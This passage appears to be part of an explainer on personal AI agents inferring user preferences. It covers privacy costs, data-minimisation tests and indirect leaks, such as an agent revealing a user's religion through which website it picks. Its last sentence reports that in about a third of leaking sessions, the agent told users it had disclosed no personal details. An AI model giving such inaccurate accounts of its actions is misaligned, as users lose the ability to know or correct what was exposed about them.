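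People also differ in how much they mind being asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether an assistant remembers this, and for some users the correct behaviour is to pick a reasonable option without asking. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) concerns agents that work for the same person over a long period. One answer may help with many later tasks, so a question could be worth asking even if the current booking alone doesn't justify it.

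### The privacy cost of inferring wants

To guess someone's usual restaurant, an agent needs records of where they have eaten, and those records may also reveal their religion, their health or an affair. According to *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), once people give an assistant broad access to their email, calendar and purchases, they no longer control which information it uses for a task or what else it infers. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) makes a similar point about chatbot conversations, where separate remarks can together reveal things people didn't expect.

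The usual remedy is *data minimisation*, which means using only the personal information a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that this is hard for agents because someone first has to work out what data a request in ordinary language requires. Under the test in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent should not use an item if it could complete the task correctly without it.

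Removing one item at a time to see whether the result changes works well for a request to copy a figure from a report, but badly for inferring wants. If twenty past bookings all show that Jordan likes to sit at the bar, removing any one of them leaves that conclusion unchanged. The test would then exclude all twenty, leaving no evidence for the preference.

A limit on the number of records might work better. In tests by Ning and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable choices right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. Giving it the full list of 3,051 events did not improve on that. Something still has to search the full list to find those 50, but a simple program on the phone could do that and send nothing else to the model.

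Other people can draw conclusions from what an agent does, even when it can read only limited information. If an assistant arranging a work dinner considers only places that serve no alcohol, colleagues may infer something the user never told them. *InferPriv* (2026) studies such indirect leaks, which earlier privacy tests for assistants mostly didn't cover.

*AgentTell* (2026) found such leaks when agents used websites. For example, an agent that registers its user through the page for a particular congregation reveals the user's religion. Suppose 5% of visitors belong to that congregation, and an agent picks the page 90% of the time for members and 1% of the time for others. By Bayes' rule, a user whose agent picks the page has an 83% chance of being a member. Agents can often avoid this. In 88% of sessions where they could have revealed a user's health provider, they typed in the details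 by hand instead. In about a third of the 4,663 sessions that did leak something, the agent told the user it had disclosed no personal details.
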